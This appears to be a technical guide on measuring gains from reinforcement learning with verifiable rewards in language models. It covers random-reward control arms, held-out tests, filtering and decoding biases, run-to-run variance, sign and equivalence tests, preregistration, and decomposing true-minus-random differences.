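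A model's score can rise just because it leaves fewer questions blank. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared models of the same size on factual questions. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 questions unanswered, while a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning left 103. On the questions that both attempted, the reasoning model was slightly less accurate, at 10.0% against 12.5%. A model trained only on worked examples left 102 blank, so the effect isn't unique to reinforcement learning.

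Many training set-ups also use the same function to extract answers for both the reward and the reported accuracy. A small experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, trained a Qwen model of half a billion parameters with a reward that counted an answer only if it appeared between special tags. Accuracy measured this way rose from 10.0% to 27.0%, but the share of responses with tags also rose, from 41.7% to 89.0%. Dividing accuracy by the share of tagged responses shows that accuracy among those responses rose from 24% to 30%. If it had stayed at 24%, the overall score would still have reached 21%, so about two-thirds of the apparent gain came from using the tags more often. Testing on new problems would not have revealed this if the same function had scored them.

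### How filtering changes the average

Filters like DAPO's, which discard groups with uniform rewards, can also distort the training curve. If the curve averages only the groups that remain, it no longer measures the model's accuracy. *NGRPO* (2025) reports lower average training rewards for its GRPO variant and for DAPO, and attributes them to the filter removing groups where every answer is right.

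If the model solves every problem with probability p and each group has N rollouts, the average accuracy in the remaining groups is

$$\frac{p-p^N}{1-p^N-(1-p)^N}$$

With eight rollouts, a model that is right 5% of the time appears to be right 15%, and one that is right 95% of the time appears to be right 85%. An improvement from 5% to 95% therefore appears as a gain of 70 points instead of 90.

The distortion can be worse when problems vary in difficulty. Suppose a model always solves 30% of the problems, solves another 40% half the time, and never solves the rest. Its accuracy is 50%. After training, it always solves 50% of the problems, still solves 40% half the time, and never solves the remaining 10%, so its accuracy is 70%. Only the problems it solves half the time pass the filter, before and after training, so the filtered curve stays at 50%.

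In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.5 9B to fix bugs in software projects, using three training variants. The average reward stayed flat in all three, while the share of held-out bugs that the model fixed rose from 44.5% to between 49.7% and 51.6%. They had expected the flat curve because each step used different tasks and a filter changed which of them stayed in the batch. In the standard variant, the filter rejected 34.3% of groups.

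The changing tasks may matter more than the filter. Each batch held only 16 tasks, so differences in difficulty between batches could easily hide a gain of five to seven points. The plotted average also covers all sampled groups, which may include those the filter rejected.

Filtering biases comparisons between the two arms. The filter selects groups by correctness in the true-reward arm but by coin flips in the random-reward arm, where it keeps almost every group. If both models are right 5% of the time, the logged correctness after filtering is 15% in the true-reward arm and 5% in the random-reward arm. The true-reward arm therefore appears ten points better before either model has learned anything. At an accuracy of 95% the bias reverses, and the true-reward arm appears ten points worse.

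The remedy is to average logged correctness over all rollouts before filtering. In the true-reward arm, this needs no extra verifier calls. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, draws 12 times as many problems as each step needs, samples 16 responses to each, and calculates all the rewards before it picks the groups to train on, so the rejected groups' scores are already available to log. In a coin arm, the experimenter has to run the verifier on the rejected groups as well.

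### Sampled answers and likeliest answers

The model samples its training rollouts, but many held-out tests use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. The same change in the model can therefore affect training and test scores differently.

Suppose that on 60% of problems a model gives the right answer with probability 0.7. On the other 40% it gives the right answer with probability 0.2, and some wrong answer is more likely. Its sampled accuracy is

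$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.50$$

For simplicity, this example assumes that greedy decoding always produces the model's most likely answer. Greedy accuracy is then 60%, because that answer is right on exactly the 60% of problems where the model does well. If training only makes the model give its most likely answer every time, sampled accuracy rises from 50% to 60% and greedy accuracy stays at 60%.

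The same training lowers scores on tests that allow several attempts at each problem and count it as solved if any attempt is right.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer | 50% | 60% |
| Greedy answer | 60% | 60% |
| At least one right in two samples | 69% | 60% |
| At least one right in eight samples | 93% | 60% |

The extra ten points help anyone who samples the model once, but the model can't solve any problem it couldn't solve before. Random rewards could plausibly produce this pattern, since Chen and colleagues found that clipping tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers even when rewards are coin flips. Logged correctness in the random-reward arm would then rise while accuracy on a greedy held-out test stayed flat. An experimenter who saw only those two curves might blame memorization when the cause was the difference in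 decoding. Measuring both sampled and greedy accuracy on the same held-out problems distinguishes the two explanations.

Ma and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0 during training, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and used greedy decoding for held-out tests. Their training and held-out curves therefore differed in decoding as well as in problems. They note that the training curve measures what the model is optimizing, while the held-out curve measures whether its programs pass on new tasks. In their runs the two curves moved together, so the distinction didn't change the conclusion.

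In the small GSM8K experiment, one run appeared to improve or worsen the model depending on how accuracy was measured. The run rewarded the model when the last number in its response was correct. With sampled answers and the same extraction rule, accuracy rose from 26.5% to 32.5%. With greedy answers and a separate language model as the judge, the trained model got 16 of 50 test problems right (32%), against 23 (46%) for the untrained model. These results come from a single seed, and the two measurements differed in their extraction rule as well as in decoding, so they are weak evidence about which reward trains a model best.

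### How much the settings can move a score

Tu and colleagues retested seven published models under common settings, with the same verifier and family of prompts and with scores averaged over 32 single attempts per problem. They compared the results with the scores the models' developers had reported. The table gives some of the larger differences.

| Model | Test | Reported | Common settings | Difference |
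|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 30.9% | 15.8 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | Minerva | 48.0% | 39.3% | 8.7 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 39.3% | 31.5% | 7.9 |
| Polaris-7B-Preview | AIME 2024 | 72.6% | 66.5% | 6.1 |
| Polaris-7B-Preview | AMC 2023 | 89.0% | 93.6% | −4.6 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | AMC 2023 | 79.3% | 85.7% | −6.4 |

The reported score was higher in eight of the 14 comparisons and lower in six, so developers' choices didn't always raise their models' scores. The average difference was only about two points. The group attributes the differences to the number of attempts, prompts, test versions and scoring rules. On the AIME exams, changing only the seed and decoding settings can move a score by three to five points.

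These figures compare two scores for the same trained model, so they don't measure how much any model gained from training or how much of that gain would remain under common settings. They do show why both arms of a controlled experiment need the same settings. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, the true-reward arm beat the random-reward arm by 7.7 points on MATH-500, and several of the differences in the table are about that size. If an experimenter took one arm's score from a published report and measured the other arm themselves, a difference in settings alone could create or hide a lead that large.

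Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for reporting gains. Researchers would give the trained model and its baseline the same number of attempts, and plot accuracy against the number of attempts. Such a curve would have shown that the trained model in the worked example leads with one attempt but trails with two. Researchers would also report the rate of unanswered questions, how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and results on at least one test that shows no sign of contamination.

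### A measurement plan

Before either arm starts, the experimenter should hold out two groups of problems, one from the same source as the training problems and one from a different source. If logged correctness rises but the score on the first group doesn't, the model has probably memorized its training problems, provided that both measurements use the same decoding and scoring rules. A model that improves on the first group but not the second may have learned habits that suit only one style of problem.

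When some problems are closely related, a random split can put them in both the training and held-out sets. Ma and colleagues kept near-duplicate programs on the same side of the split. For tasks drawn from software projects, they put five projects entirely in training and six entirely in the held-out set, and divided the largest between the two. Of the 109 held-out programming tasks, 62 came from projects the model had never trained on.

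They also tested the trained models on three problem sets from elsewhere. On tasks where the model had to write both the code and the proof, the shares of programs that passed were as follows.

| Test | Relation to training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, held-out part | Same source | 66.1% | 93.5% |
| HumanEval-Dafny | New source, same language | 67.9% | 92.4% |
| HumanEval-Nagini | New source, same verifier, simpler tasks | 40.7% | 54.4% |
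| HumanEval-Verus | New source, language and verifier | 17.2% | 36.6% |

Memorized training answers are unlikely to explain a gain in a language that was absent from the training. The size of the gain on DafnyBench is less certain, because the group reported the checkpoint with the highest held-out score, and picking the best of many scores favours lucky ones. The other three tests avoid this bias if the group did not use them to choose the checkpoint. Yao and colleagues addressed the bias by choosing checkpoints on 50 validation tasks and reporting results on 200 others. A random-reward experiment avoids it if both arms stop at a step fixed in advance.

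The base model and both arms should get the same prompt, decoding rules and token limit. To guard against a misleadingly low starting score, the experimenter can choose the prompt by trying several on the base model with a separate set of problems. The token limit should be high enough that few responses reach it, and the experimenter should report the share that do for each arm. If the random-reward arm's responses get longer and the true-reward arm's get shorter, a tight limit will exaggerate the verifier's benefit.

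The held-out test needs an answer extractor that is independent of the reward. If the reward requires a box around the answer, the test can use a rule or a language model that finds the final answer wherever it appears, once someone has checked a sample of its decisions by hand. The experimenter should save all the test responses and score them with both extractors. If the true-reward arm leads only under the reward's own extractor, training with the verifier has mainly changed how the model presents its answers.

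These tests take little compute compared with training. Suppose each of the two groups has 500 problems, and the model gives four sampled answers and one greedy answer to each problem at steps 0, 100, 200 and 300, for a total of 20,000 responses. Training for 300 steps with 1,024 rollouts per step produces 307,200 responses, so the tests add less than 7% to the number generated.

### Which explanations each check can rule out

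Held-out tests are standard practice, but a random-reward arm is still needed alongside them, because Qwen2.5-Math improved on MATH-500 even when its rewards were random. The random-reward arm can't replace held-out tests either. If the true-reward arm memorizes its training problems, its logged correctness rises while the random-reward arm's does not, and the comparison makes memorization look like a success for the verifier.

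| Rival explanation for the rise | Does a held-out test expose it? | Does a random-reward arm expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorized answers to training problems | Yes | No |
| Filtering changed which problems count | Yes | No |
| The algorithm strengthens answers that were already likely | No, the score can rise on new problems too | Yes |
| A poor prompt lowered the starting score | Not if the test uses the same prompt | Yes, because it affects both arms |
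| The reward taught the answer format | Only with an independent extractor | No |
| The base model had seen the test | Only if some problems are newer than the model | Sometimes, if the random-reward arm rises too |
| The verifier rewards the wrong thing | Not if the same verifier scores the test | No |

To see how the two checks work together, suppose logged correctness rises by 30 points in the true-reward arm and 5 in the random-reward arm, while held-out scores rise by 8 and 5 points respectively.

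| | True-reward arm | Random-reward arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in logged correctness | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| Gain on held-out problems | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The verifier's advantage over the control on new problems is 3 points, or 15 correct answers on a test of 500 problems. A researcher who ran both arms without a held-out test would credit the verifier with 25 points, and one who used a held-out test without a control would credit it with 8.

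## Deciding how many runs to make and how to compare them

A 3-point advantage on held-out problems may be no larger than the gap between two runs of the same arm. Oertell and colleagues saw GRPO with random rewards improve a model with one seed and damage it with another. An experimenter therefore needs several runs of each arm and a way to compare the arms that accounts for chance differences between runs.

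### How far apart the runs can end

Mao and colleagues measured this spread in 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, 25 from pretraining and 12 from mid-training, the later stage that uses a more curated mixture of text. From each checkpoint they made four runs with true rewards and eight with random ones. They trained each run for 500 updates, then tested it on the same 200 held-out arithmetic problems.

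At the first mid-training checkpoint, where random rewards raised scores by a mean of 26.8 points, the average final score was about 40%. Four of the eight runs ended at 59.0% or more, and the other four at 17.5% or less. Someone who made only one run would have been as likely to conclude that random rewards greatly improve the model as that they don't help.

Runs with true rewards can vary just as much. The next checkpoint started at 19.0%, and the runs on the four seeds that both arms shared ended as follows:

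| Seed | True rewards | Random rewards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% | 0.0% | 22.5 |
| 2 | 25.5% | 12.5% | 13.0 |
| 3 | 90.5% | 15.5% | 75.0 |
| 4 | 26.5% | 78.0% | −51.5 |

An experimenter who used only the fourth seed would have reported that random rewards beat true ones by 51.5 points.

### Three stages of response to training

Mao and colleagues divide the checkpoints into three stages according to which rewards help.

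| Stage | Which rewards help | Example | Mean gain, true rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Neither | Early pretraining | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Receptive | Only true ones | End of pretraining | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Autodidactic (self-taught) | Both | Start of mid-training | 85.9 | 26.8 |

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that a model might be dormant because it almost never produces the desired behavior, leaving a reward for final success with nothing to reinforce. They found that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward for partial progress can overcome this, so a model may be dormant under one reward but not another.

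The label "autodidactic" fits the best runs better than the average run. Of the 96 random-reward runs from mid-training checkpoints, 15 ended at 50% or more, while none of the 200 from pretraining checkpoints did. But the mean gain was negative at four of the twelve mid-training checkpoints.

The random-reward arm must start from the same base model as the true-reward arm, because even two checkpoints with the same score can respond differently to training. Two pretraining checkpoints both scored 3.5%, but with true rewards, the best run from the earlier one reached 8.5% and the best run from the later one reached 55.0%. How well a checkpoint responds also depends on the task. The earlier checkpoint barely improved at arithmetic but reached 97.5% on questions about invented facts.

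The training prompts matter too. Clay and colleagues found that random rewards on a broad range of prompts made a model's outputs more varied and caused a catastrophic loss of ability. Mao and colleagues cite one case from that paper in which Qwen2.5-Math improved when trained with random rewards on mathematics, but when trained on WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, it barely improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another. A random-reward result from another checkpoint, task or set of prompts is therefore a poor substitute for running the control.

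### The mean, the best run and the share that jump

Researchers can summarize a set of runs by the mean, the best run or the share of runs that improve sharply. The table shows how much these summaries can differ for random rewards at five of the mid-training checkpoints, with eight runs each.

| Tokens into mid-training | Score before | Mean score after | Best run | Runs that gained over 10 points |
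|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 13.5% | 40.3% | 77.5% | 4 |
| 13 billion | 19.0% | 7.3% | 20.0% | 0 |
| 34 billion | 14.5% | 23.9% | 40.5% | 4 |
| 38 billion | 21.0% | 22.5% | 82.0% | 2 |
| 50 billion | 20.5% | 13.8% | 23.5% | 0 |

Comparing mean gains is the right way to estimate how much the verifier adds on average. The best run shows only that a large gain is possible. At 38 billion tokens, for example, the best run gained 61 points, but the average gain was 1.5. The best gain also tends to rise with the number of runs, so comparing the best of four true-reward runs with the best of eight random-reward runs favours the random arm.

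The share of random-reward runs that jump estimates the probability that one such run would produce a misleading rise, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Eight runs give a poor estimate. If four of the eight jump, the 95% interval for the underlying rate is 16% to 84%. If a working verifier makes the curve rise in 90% of runs, the likelihood ratio could then be anywhere from 1.1, which is almost no evidence that the verifier works, to 5.7.

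The experimenter also has to define a jump before seeing the results. Mao and colleagues use two thresholds: a gain of more than 10 points, and reaching 50%. At 34 billion tokens, four of the eight runs met the first threshold, but none met the second.

A few runs can miss a rare jump. At 50 billion tokens, none of the first eight random-reward runs jumped. When Mao and colleagues added 24 more seeds, three of the new runs jumped, and two of those ended above 75%. Over all 32 runs, the mean fell by 6.6 points, and 15 runs ended at 5% or below. Random rewards usually damaged this checkpoint but occasionally improved it a lot.

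If none of n runs jumps, the upper end of the 95% interval for the underlying rate is

$$1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

If no run shows a jump, the upper limit on the probability of a jump in any one run is 37% after eight runs and 21% after 16. Bringing the limit below 10% takes 36 runs without a jump. A few runs may therefore be enough to show that random rewards can produce a rise, but showing that they rarely do takes many.

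### What a handful of pairs can show

A sign test is a simple way to compare the arms. The experimenter pairs each true-reward run with the random-reward run that has the same seed and counts how often the true-reward arm wins. If the rewards made no difference, each arm would be equally likely to win each pair. The chance that all five pairs favour the same arm is then

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625$$

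The p-value is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed if the arms were equally good. Researchers conventionally require it to be below 0.05, which is impossible with five pairs of runs, however large the differences are.

| Pairs | p-value if all agree | p-value if one disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.219 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.070 |
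| 9 | 0.004 | 0.039 |

In a two-sided sign test, six pairs of true-reward and random-reward runs give a p-value of 0.031 if all six differ in the same direction. With nine pairs, the p-value can be below 0.05 even if one pair goes the other way. At 38 billion tokens into mid-training, true rewards beat random ones by 90.1 points on average and won in all four pairs, but the p-value was still 0.125. Mao and colleagues used a permutation test, which also takes the size of the differences into account. Because it works by reversing the signs of the differences, its minimum p-value for a given number of pairs is the same as the sign test's. A t-test can give a smaller p-value, but with so few pairs it relies on the differences being roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful when scores jump in some runs and collapse in others.

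A one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction only, halves the minimum p-value. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) therefore gives a minimum of 0.031 for five pairs. A one-sided test is legitimate if the experimenter chooses the direction in advance.

Counting jumps uses even less of the data, because pairs in which both runs jump or neither does don't favour either arm. In an experiment by Mao and colleagues, five runs started with 50 steps of true rewards and five with 50 steps of inverted rewards, then all ten continued with random rewards. Three runs in the first group jumped and none in the second. Only three pairs differed, so the p-value, the probability of a result at least this one-sided if the arms were equally good, is 2 × (1/2)³, or 0.25.

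Testing each model on more problems can't replace more training runs, because all of a model's answers are affected by the same chance variation in its training. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested whether GRPO improved a Qwen model already trained on worked answers. On tasks with unfamiliar wording, GRPO added 0.33 points, with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.68. They trained with only one seed and calculated the interval by resampling the tasks. The interval therefore accounts for the choice of tasks, but a second training run could still give a result outside it.

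### When the random-reward arm looks flat

A report that random rewards produced no significant rise can easily be mistaken for evidence that they had no effect. Suppose four random-reward runs gain 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error of the mean is 5/√4, or 2.5 points, and the multiplier for a 95% interval with four runs is 3.18. The interval is

$$1 \pm 3.18 \times 2.5 \approx -7 \text{ to } +9$$

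The result isn't significant, but it is compatible with a gain of 9 points, which is more than the 7.7 points that separated the true-reward and random-reward arms in Shao and colleagues' main experiment. With the same average and spread, 16 runs would narrow the interval to about −2 to +4.

Real runs can vary much more. The eight random-reward runs at the first mid-training checkpoint had a mean gain of 26.8 points and a standard deviation of 33, so the same calculation gives an interval of about −1 to +54 for the mean gain. Because that interval includes zero, the gain would fail the usual test for a rise, even though this control was clearly not flat. The calculation is rough because the scores fell into two separate groups.

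To claim that the random-reward arm is flat, an experimenter needs an equivalence test. The experimenter first sets a margin, the largest change that would be too small to matter, then usually calculates a 90% confidence interval for the mean change and makes the claim only if the whole interval lies within the margin. This is equivalent to running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a gain larger than the margin and one to rule out a loss larger than the margin.

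With a margin of 3 points, the four runs in the example fail because their 90% interval is −4.9 to +6.9. Twenty runs with the same average and spread would pass, with an interval of −0.9 to +2.9.

The margin should depend on the claim. A 3-point rise in the random-reward arm would barely affect the conclusion if the true-reward arm is expected to gain 20 points, but would account for most of the gain if it is expected to gain 4. The experimenter must set the margin before seeing the results, because one can always find a wide enough margin afterwards. Zhang used a one-sided version in a study of a leaky verifier, setting a margin of 1.5 points before collecting any data. With five seeds, the upper limit on the loss was 0.75 points, so the study could rule out a loss as large as the margin.

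### Comparing the arms with each other

Even with a reasonable number of runs, it can be misleading to test each arm against its own starting score, as many people would, and conclude that the verifier works if only the true-reward arm rises significantly. Suppose each arm has 16 runs, and the gains in each have a standard deviation of 12 points.

| Quantity | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the true-reward arm | 8 | 1.6 to 14.4 |
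| Gain in the random-reward arm | 4 | −2.4 to 10.4 |
| True-minus-random difference | 4 | −4.7 to 12.7 |

The true-reward arm rises significantly and the random-reward arm doesn't, but there is no good evidence that they differ. Only the last row tests whether the verifier made a difference.

Sagtani and Garg show how much a comparison with the base model can overstate the benefit of reinforcement learning. On the tasks with unfamiliar wording, their full training procedure gained 51.8 points over the base model, but training on worked answers alone gained 51.5. GRPO therefore added only 0.3 points, less than 1% of the total gain. Their study had no random-reward arm, but the same reasoning applies to studies that include one.

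The starting score can also depend heavily on how the experimenter extracts the answers. The last pretraining checkpoint in Mao and colleagues' scan scored 2.5% under their main rule. The model often answered a question, then invented and answered another, so the rule could pick the wrong number. When they ignored everything from the invented question onward, the same model scored 41.5%. A change in this habit during training could therefore look like a huge gain. Comparing the arms doesn't fully solve the problem, because one arm may lose the habit while the other keeps it. The experimenter should therefore check the difference between the arms under both rules.

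### Pairing and tuning

Runs with the same seed should start from identical weights and see the same problems in the same order. If each arm's scores have a standard deviation of σ and paired runs have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their difference is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

If the scores in each arm have a standard deviation of 5 points across runs, the difference between paired runs has a standard deviation of 7.1 points when the runs are uncorrelated and 5.0 points when their correlation is 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 therefore roughly halves the number of pairs needed for a given precision. Pairing may help less in practice, because the arms receive different rewards from the first update and soon diverge.

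Giving both arms the same seed doesn't guarantee a matched pair. In Zhang's main experiment, the two arms began with identical rollouts for four of the five seeds but not for the fifth. Comparing the first rollouts would reveal a mismatch before the experimenter spends money on the rest of the run. The choice of test problems shouldn't depend on the seed. It did in an early set of runs by Mao and colleagues, and the same untrained checkpoint scored from 16.0% to 27.0%.

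Both arms should use the same settings. Mao and colleagues included a small extra term only in their random-reward arm, and this may account for part of the difference between their arms. The term is unlikely to explain a 90-point gap, but it could matter if the gap were only a few points.

Tuning only one arm can by itself create a difference between the arms, because the best of several settings benefits from luck, just as the best of several runs does. The experimenter should discard the runs used for tuning and compare the arms on new seeds. Another option is to run both arms at two or three learning rates listed in advance and report every result.

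### Fixing the plan before the runs

Both arms should stop at the same step, chosen beforehand, because high scores under random rewards often don't last. Of the 96 random-reward runs in mid-training, 35 reached 50% at one of the scheduled tests, but only 15 of them ended at 50% or higher. Judging each run by its best score instead of its final one would have more than doubled the apparent successes. In a related experiment with unrelated exam questions as training prompts, one run reached 86.0% at step 300 and ended at 22.5%, while another rose from 18.5% to 86.5% in the last 100 steps.

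Preregistration means recording the plan, preferably in public, before collecting the data. For a random-reward experiment, the plan should include the number of seeds, the final step, the main comparison, the equivalence margin and the definition of a jump. If the experimenter may add seeds later, the plan should also specify when, because adding runs until the result becomes significant makes a false positive more likely.

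The plan should also name the scoring rule, because a researcher who could choose it afterwards could report either a large gain or none. When Mao and colleagues required the answer in the requested format, all 15 random-reward runs that had ended at 50% or more fell below 50%, and 11 scored zero, although the runs did produce more correct answers.

Naming one main comparison in advance similarly limits the freedom to choose a comparison after seeing the results. At 50 billion tokens, 25 of the 32 random-reward runs fell and six rose, which gives an uncorrected p-value of 0.0009. Mao and colleagues ran 150 such tests, and correcting for that number raised the p-value to 0.13. If they had named this one comparison in advance, it would have needed no correction.

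Sagtani and Garg decided in advance how to word their conclusions. They would describe a null result as no detectable gain at the scale they tested, not as proof that reinforcement learning adds nothing, and would use strong language only for effects of at least 5 points. They changed their main question after a pilot, but they recorded the change before the full run and used tasks that the pilot hadn't used.

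### What the runs cost

Small experiments are cheap to repeat. Sagtani and Garg spent \$8.69 in total to train and test a 3-billion-parameter model, at about a dollar per GPU-hour. Mao and colleagues made the 64 runs of their shared-response experiment in about 17 GPU-hours, partly because the responses were short and they trained only a small set of added weights. Each of Shao and colleagues' runs, however, took about a day on eight GPUs. Nine pairs on that scale would take about 3,500 GPU-hours and cost several thousand dollars.

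An experimenter on a tight budget can start with three random-reward runs. If half of such runs jump, there is an 88% chance of seeing at least one jump, and one clear jump is enough to show that a rise doesn't require the verifier. If only one in ten jumps, the chance falls to 27%, so three flat runs are weak evidence that random reward doesn't produce jumps. The experimenter can then run six to nine pairs of random-reward and true-reward runs, or more to support a claim that the control is flat. If the random-reward arm varies much more than the true-reward arm, extra random-reward runs make sense, although a paired test can't include them.

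Most of the published evidence on this spread comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. An exception is QwQ-32B, which Chen and colleagues trained on random rewards. The experiments by Chen, Shao, Mao and their respective colleagues all used tasks that a model completes in a single response, so they don't measure how much runs would vary for agents, which take many actions before they receive a reward. An experimenter who trains agents should estimate the spread from a pilot rather than from the mathematics experiments.

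## Interpreting the difference between the two arms

Each arm produces two curves, one for logged correctness on the training problems and one for accuracy on held-out problems. The table lists the combinations an experimenter is most likely to see. "Flat" means the runs passed an equivalence test. The held-out scores come from an answer extractor independent of the reward.

| True arm, training | True arm, held-out | Random arm, training | Random arm, held-out | Conclusion |
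|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Flat | Flat | In this set-up, the model needs informative rewards to improve |
| Up | Up | Up | Up | The rise alone is poor evidence for the verifier, and the gap between the arms has to be examined |
| Up | Up | Up | Flat | The verifier helps on new problems, but only the held-out scores show it |
| Up | Flat | Flat | Flat | True rewards taught something that doesn't carry over, such as memorized answers |
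| Up | Flat | Up | Flat | Coin flips can't teach answers, so a difference in measurement, such as sampled against greedy answers, may explain both rises |
| Flat | Up | Flat | Flat | The verifier helps, but the training average hides it, perhaps because the problems change from step to step |
| Flat | Flat | Flat | Flat | The experiment is no test of the verifier |
| Flat | Flat | Up | Up | True rewards held back a gain that the model could have made, perhaps because of a bug or too few mixed groups |

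Flat reward and held-out curves in both arms are not evidence that the verifier failed, because the run may have been too short. In a pilot by Sagtani and Garg, 15 steps of GRPO with a deterministic grader barely changed the training reward, which averaged 0.308 over the first five steps and 0.305 over the last five. The held-out score went from 0.311 to 0.314. The model could learn the task, since training on worked answers raised its score to 0.785. When they extended GRPO to 60 steps, the model gained 1.6 points on the same test and 3.0 on tasks with unfamiliar wording. A random-reward arm beside the pilot would probably have been flat too, so the comparison would have provided no evidence about the grader.

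When all four curves rise, the conclusion depends on the true-minus-random difference, and people can easily read too much into that number.

### What the difference estimates

The true-minus-random difference estimates how much higher the final score is with the verifier's rewards than with random ones. This is a fair causal comparison, but random rewards are rarely a real alternative to a verifier. Someone deciding whether to build a verifier would want to compare it with not training the model further, or with a reward that takes less work to build.

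Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, makes this objection precise. A majority-vote reward pays a rollout for matching the model's most common answer, so it needs no answer key. If majority voting produces much of the gain, the answer key can't take the credit for that part. Let B be the base model's score, and R, M and T the final scores with random, majority-vote and true rewards. Then

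$$T - B = (R - B) + (M - R) + (T - M)$$

The true-minus-random difference is the sum of the last two terms. Gao counts only the last one, T − M, as the value of reward design.

Shao and colleagues ran all these arms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so their MATH-500 scores can go straight into the identity.

| Comparison | Scores | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Random minus base | 70.8 − 49.4 | 21.4 |
| Majority vote minus random | 76.5 − 70.8 | 5.7 |
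| True minus majority vote | 78.5 − 76.5 | 2.0 |
| True minus base | 78.5 − 49.4 | 29.1 |

Of the 7.7 points between the true-reward and random-reward arms, 5.7 were available without an answer key. The known answers added the other 2.0 points, or ten problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. The comparison doesn't match the identity exactly, because Shao and colleagues took the vote from the base model before training, while Gao takes it within each group during training.

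The identity is exact because R and M cancel when the terms are added, and it would hold with any other reward in place of majority voting. With the format reward there, the same 29.1 points split into 21.4, −7.6 and 15.3, and the answer key appears to be worth 15.3 points instead of 2.0. Both figures are correct, and which one is relevant depends on what the experimenter could use instead of the answer key. The 2.0 applies if majority voting is available, and the 15.3 applies if a format check is the only alternative.

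Gao calls the middle term self-consistency elicitation, meaning that voting makes the model more likely to give the answers it already gives most often. The name can mislead, because elicitation isn't confined to that term. The 21.4 points from random rewards probably include a good deal of elicitation too, since those rewards made Qwen write more code. Majority voting can also provide information about correctness, because it rewards right answers whenever the most common answer is right.

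### How the split changes with the model

Gao simulated GRPO without a language model to see how the three terms depend on the starting model. The simulated model's strength is the chance that its most common answer to a problem is right. The table gives the results in percentage points, and the last column is the true-minus-majority-vote difference divided by the true-minus-random difference.

| Most common answer is right | Random − base | Majority − random | True − majority | True − random | Share from the answer key |
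|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.3 | −7.6 | 26.9 | 19.3 | 139% |
| 35% | −0.2 | −5.3 | 34.8 | 29.5 | 118% |
| 50% | 0.0 | 7.9 | 20.7 | 28.7 | 72% |
| 65% | −0.2 | 17.1 | 4.8 | 21.8 | 22% |
| 80% | −0.2 | 11.6 | 0.7 | 12.2 | 5% |

A weak model's most common answer is usually wrong, so voting reinforces mistakes and the score falls. The answer key's share then exceeds 100%, because true rewards outperform voting by more than they outperform coin flips. For a strong model, voting works nearly as well as the answer key.

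The true-minus-random difference is about 20 points in both the 20% and 65% rows, but one of these models needs the answer key and the other could do most of its learning without one. The difference alone would make the verifier look equally valuable for both. Gao also tested whether the benefit of replacing voting with true rewards stays the same across models, and set a limit of 3 points on the interaction in advance. The average benefit was 9.1 points and the interaction was −8.9, so the benefit almost disappears for the stronger model. The paper gives the ratio of these two figures as 0.385, but it is 0.98. The 0.385 seems to come from dividing by the effect of model strength instead.

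The simulator leaves out the effect that made people want a random-reward arm in the first place, which is a serious limitation. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math's score by 21.4 points, the largest of the three terms, but they never change the simulator's score by more than 0.3 points, because a simulated problem has no general habits, such as writing code, that random rewards could make more common. Gao still uses the 80% setting to audit models like Qwen2.5-Math, and attributes 98% of the true-minus-random difference to majority voting. The share calculated from the published scores is about three-quarters.

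It is also unclear how strong a model has to be before voting helps. The paper puts the point where voting starts to help at about 50%, but voting already adds 7.9 points there. A separate pilot at 25% found a gain of 0.6 points, but the neighbouring rows of the table suggest a loss of about 7.

The preprint also includes some real training. Gao trained two small models for 80 steps on grade-school arithmetic and tested them on 50 held-out problems.

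| Model | Base | Random | Majority vote | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 44% | 44% | 48% | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 50% | 48% | 46% | 52% |

Gao takes these results as confirmation of the simulator, because voting helped the Qwen model and hurt the Llama model. But each problem is worth two points, so voting gained only two problems for Qwen and lost one for Llama. Gao acknowledges errors of a few points and asks readers to rely on the signs of the changes, which a single problem could reverse. Gao also describes Llama as starting weaker, although it scored higher than Qwen before training. Another check, on 24 problems, compared ways of selecting among six sampled answers and involved no training.

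In the Llama row, true rewards beat random ones by 4 points but improved the base model by only 2, because the random-reward arm fell by 2. When random rewards damage a model, the difference between the arms overstates the gain from training with the verifier. Experimenters should therefore report the base score and both arms' final scores as well as the difference.

### Why random rewards didn't cause 74% of the gain

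Qwen2.5-Math's gain with random rewards shows that an informative reward wasn't necessary for a gain of 21.4 points. That is 74% of its gain with true rewards, but it doesn't follow that 74% of the true-reward gain had nothing to do with the verifier. Whatever caused the random-reward gain may have contributed much less than 21.4 points to the true-reward arm, because the verifier could have produced the same improvement through a different mechanism.

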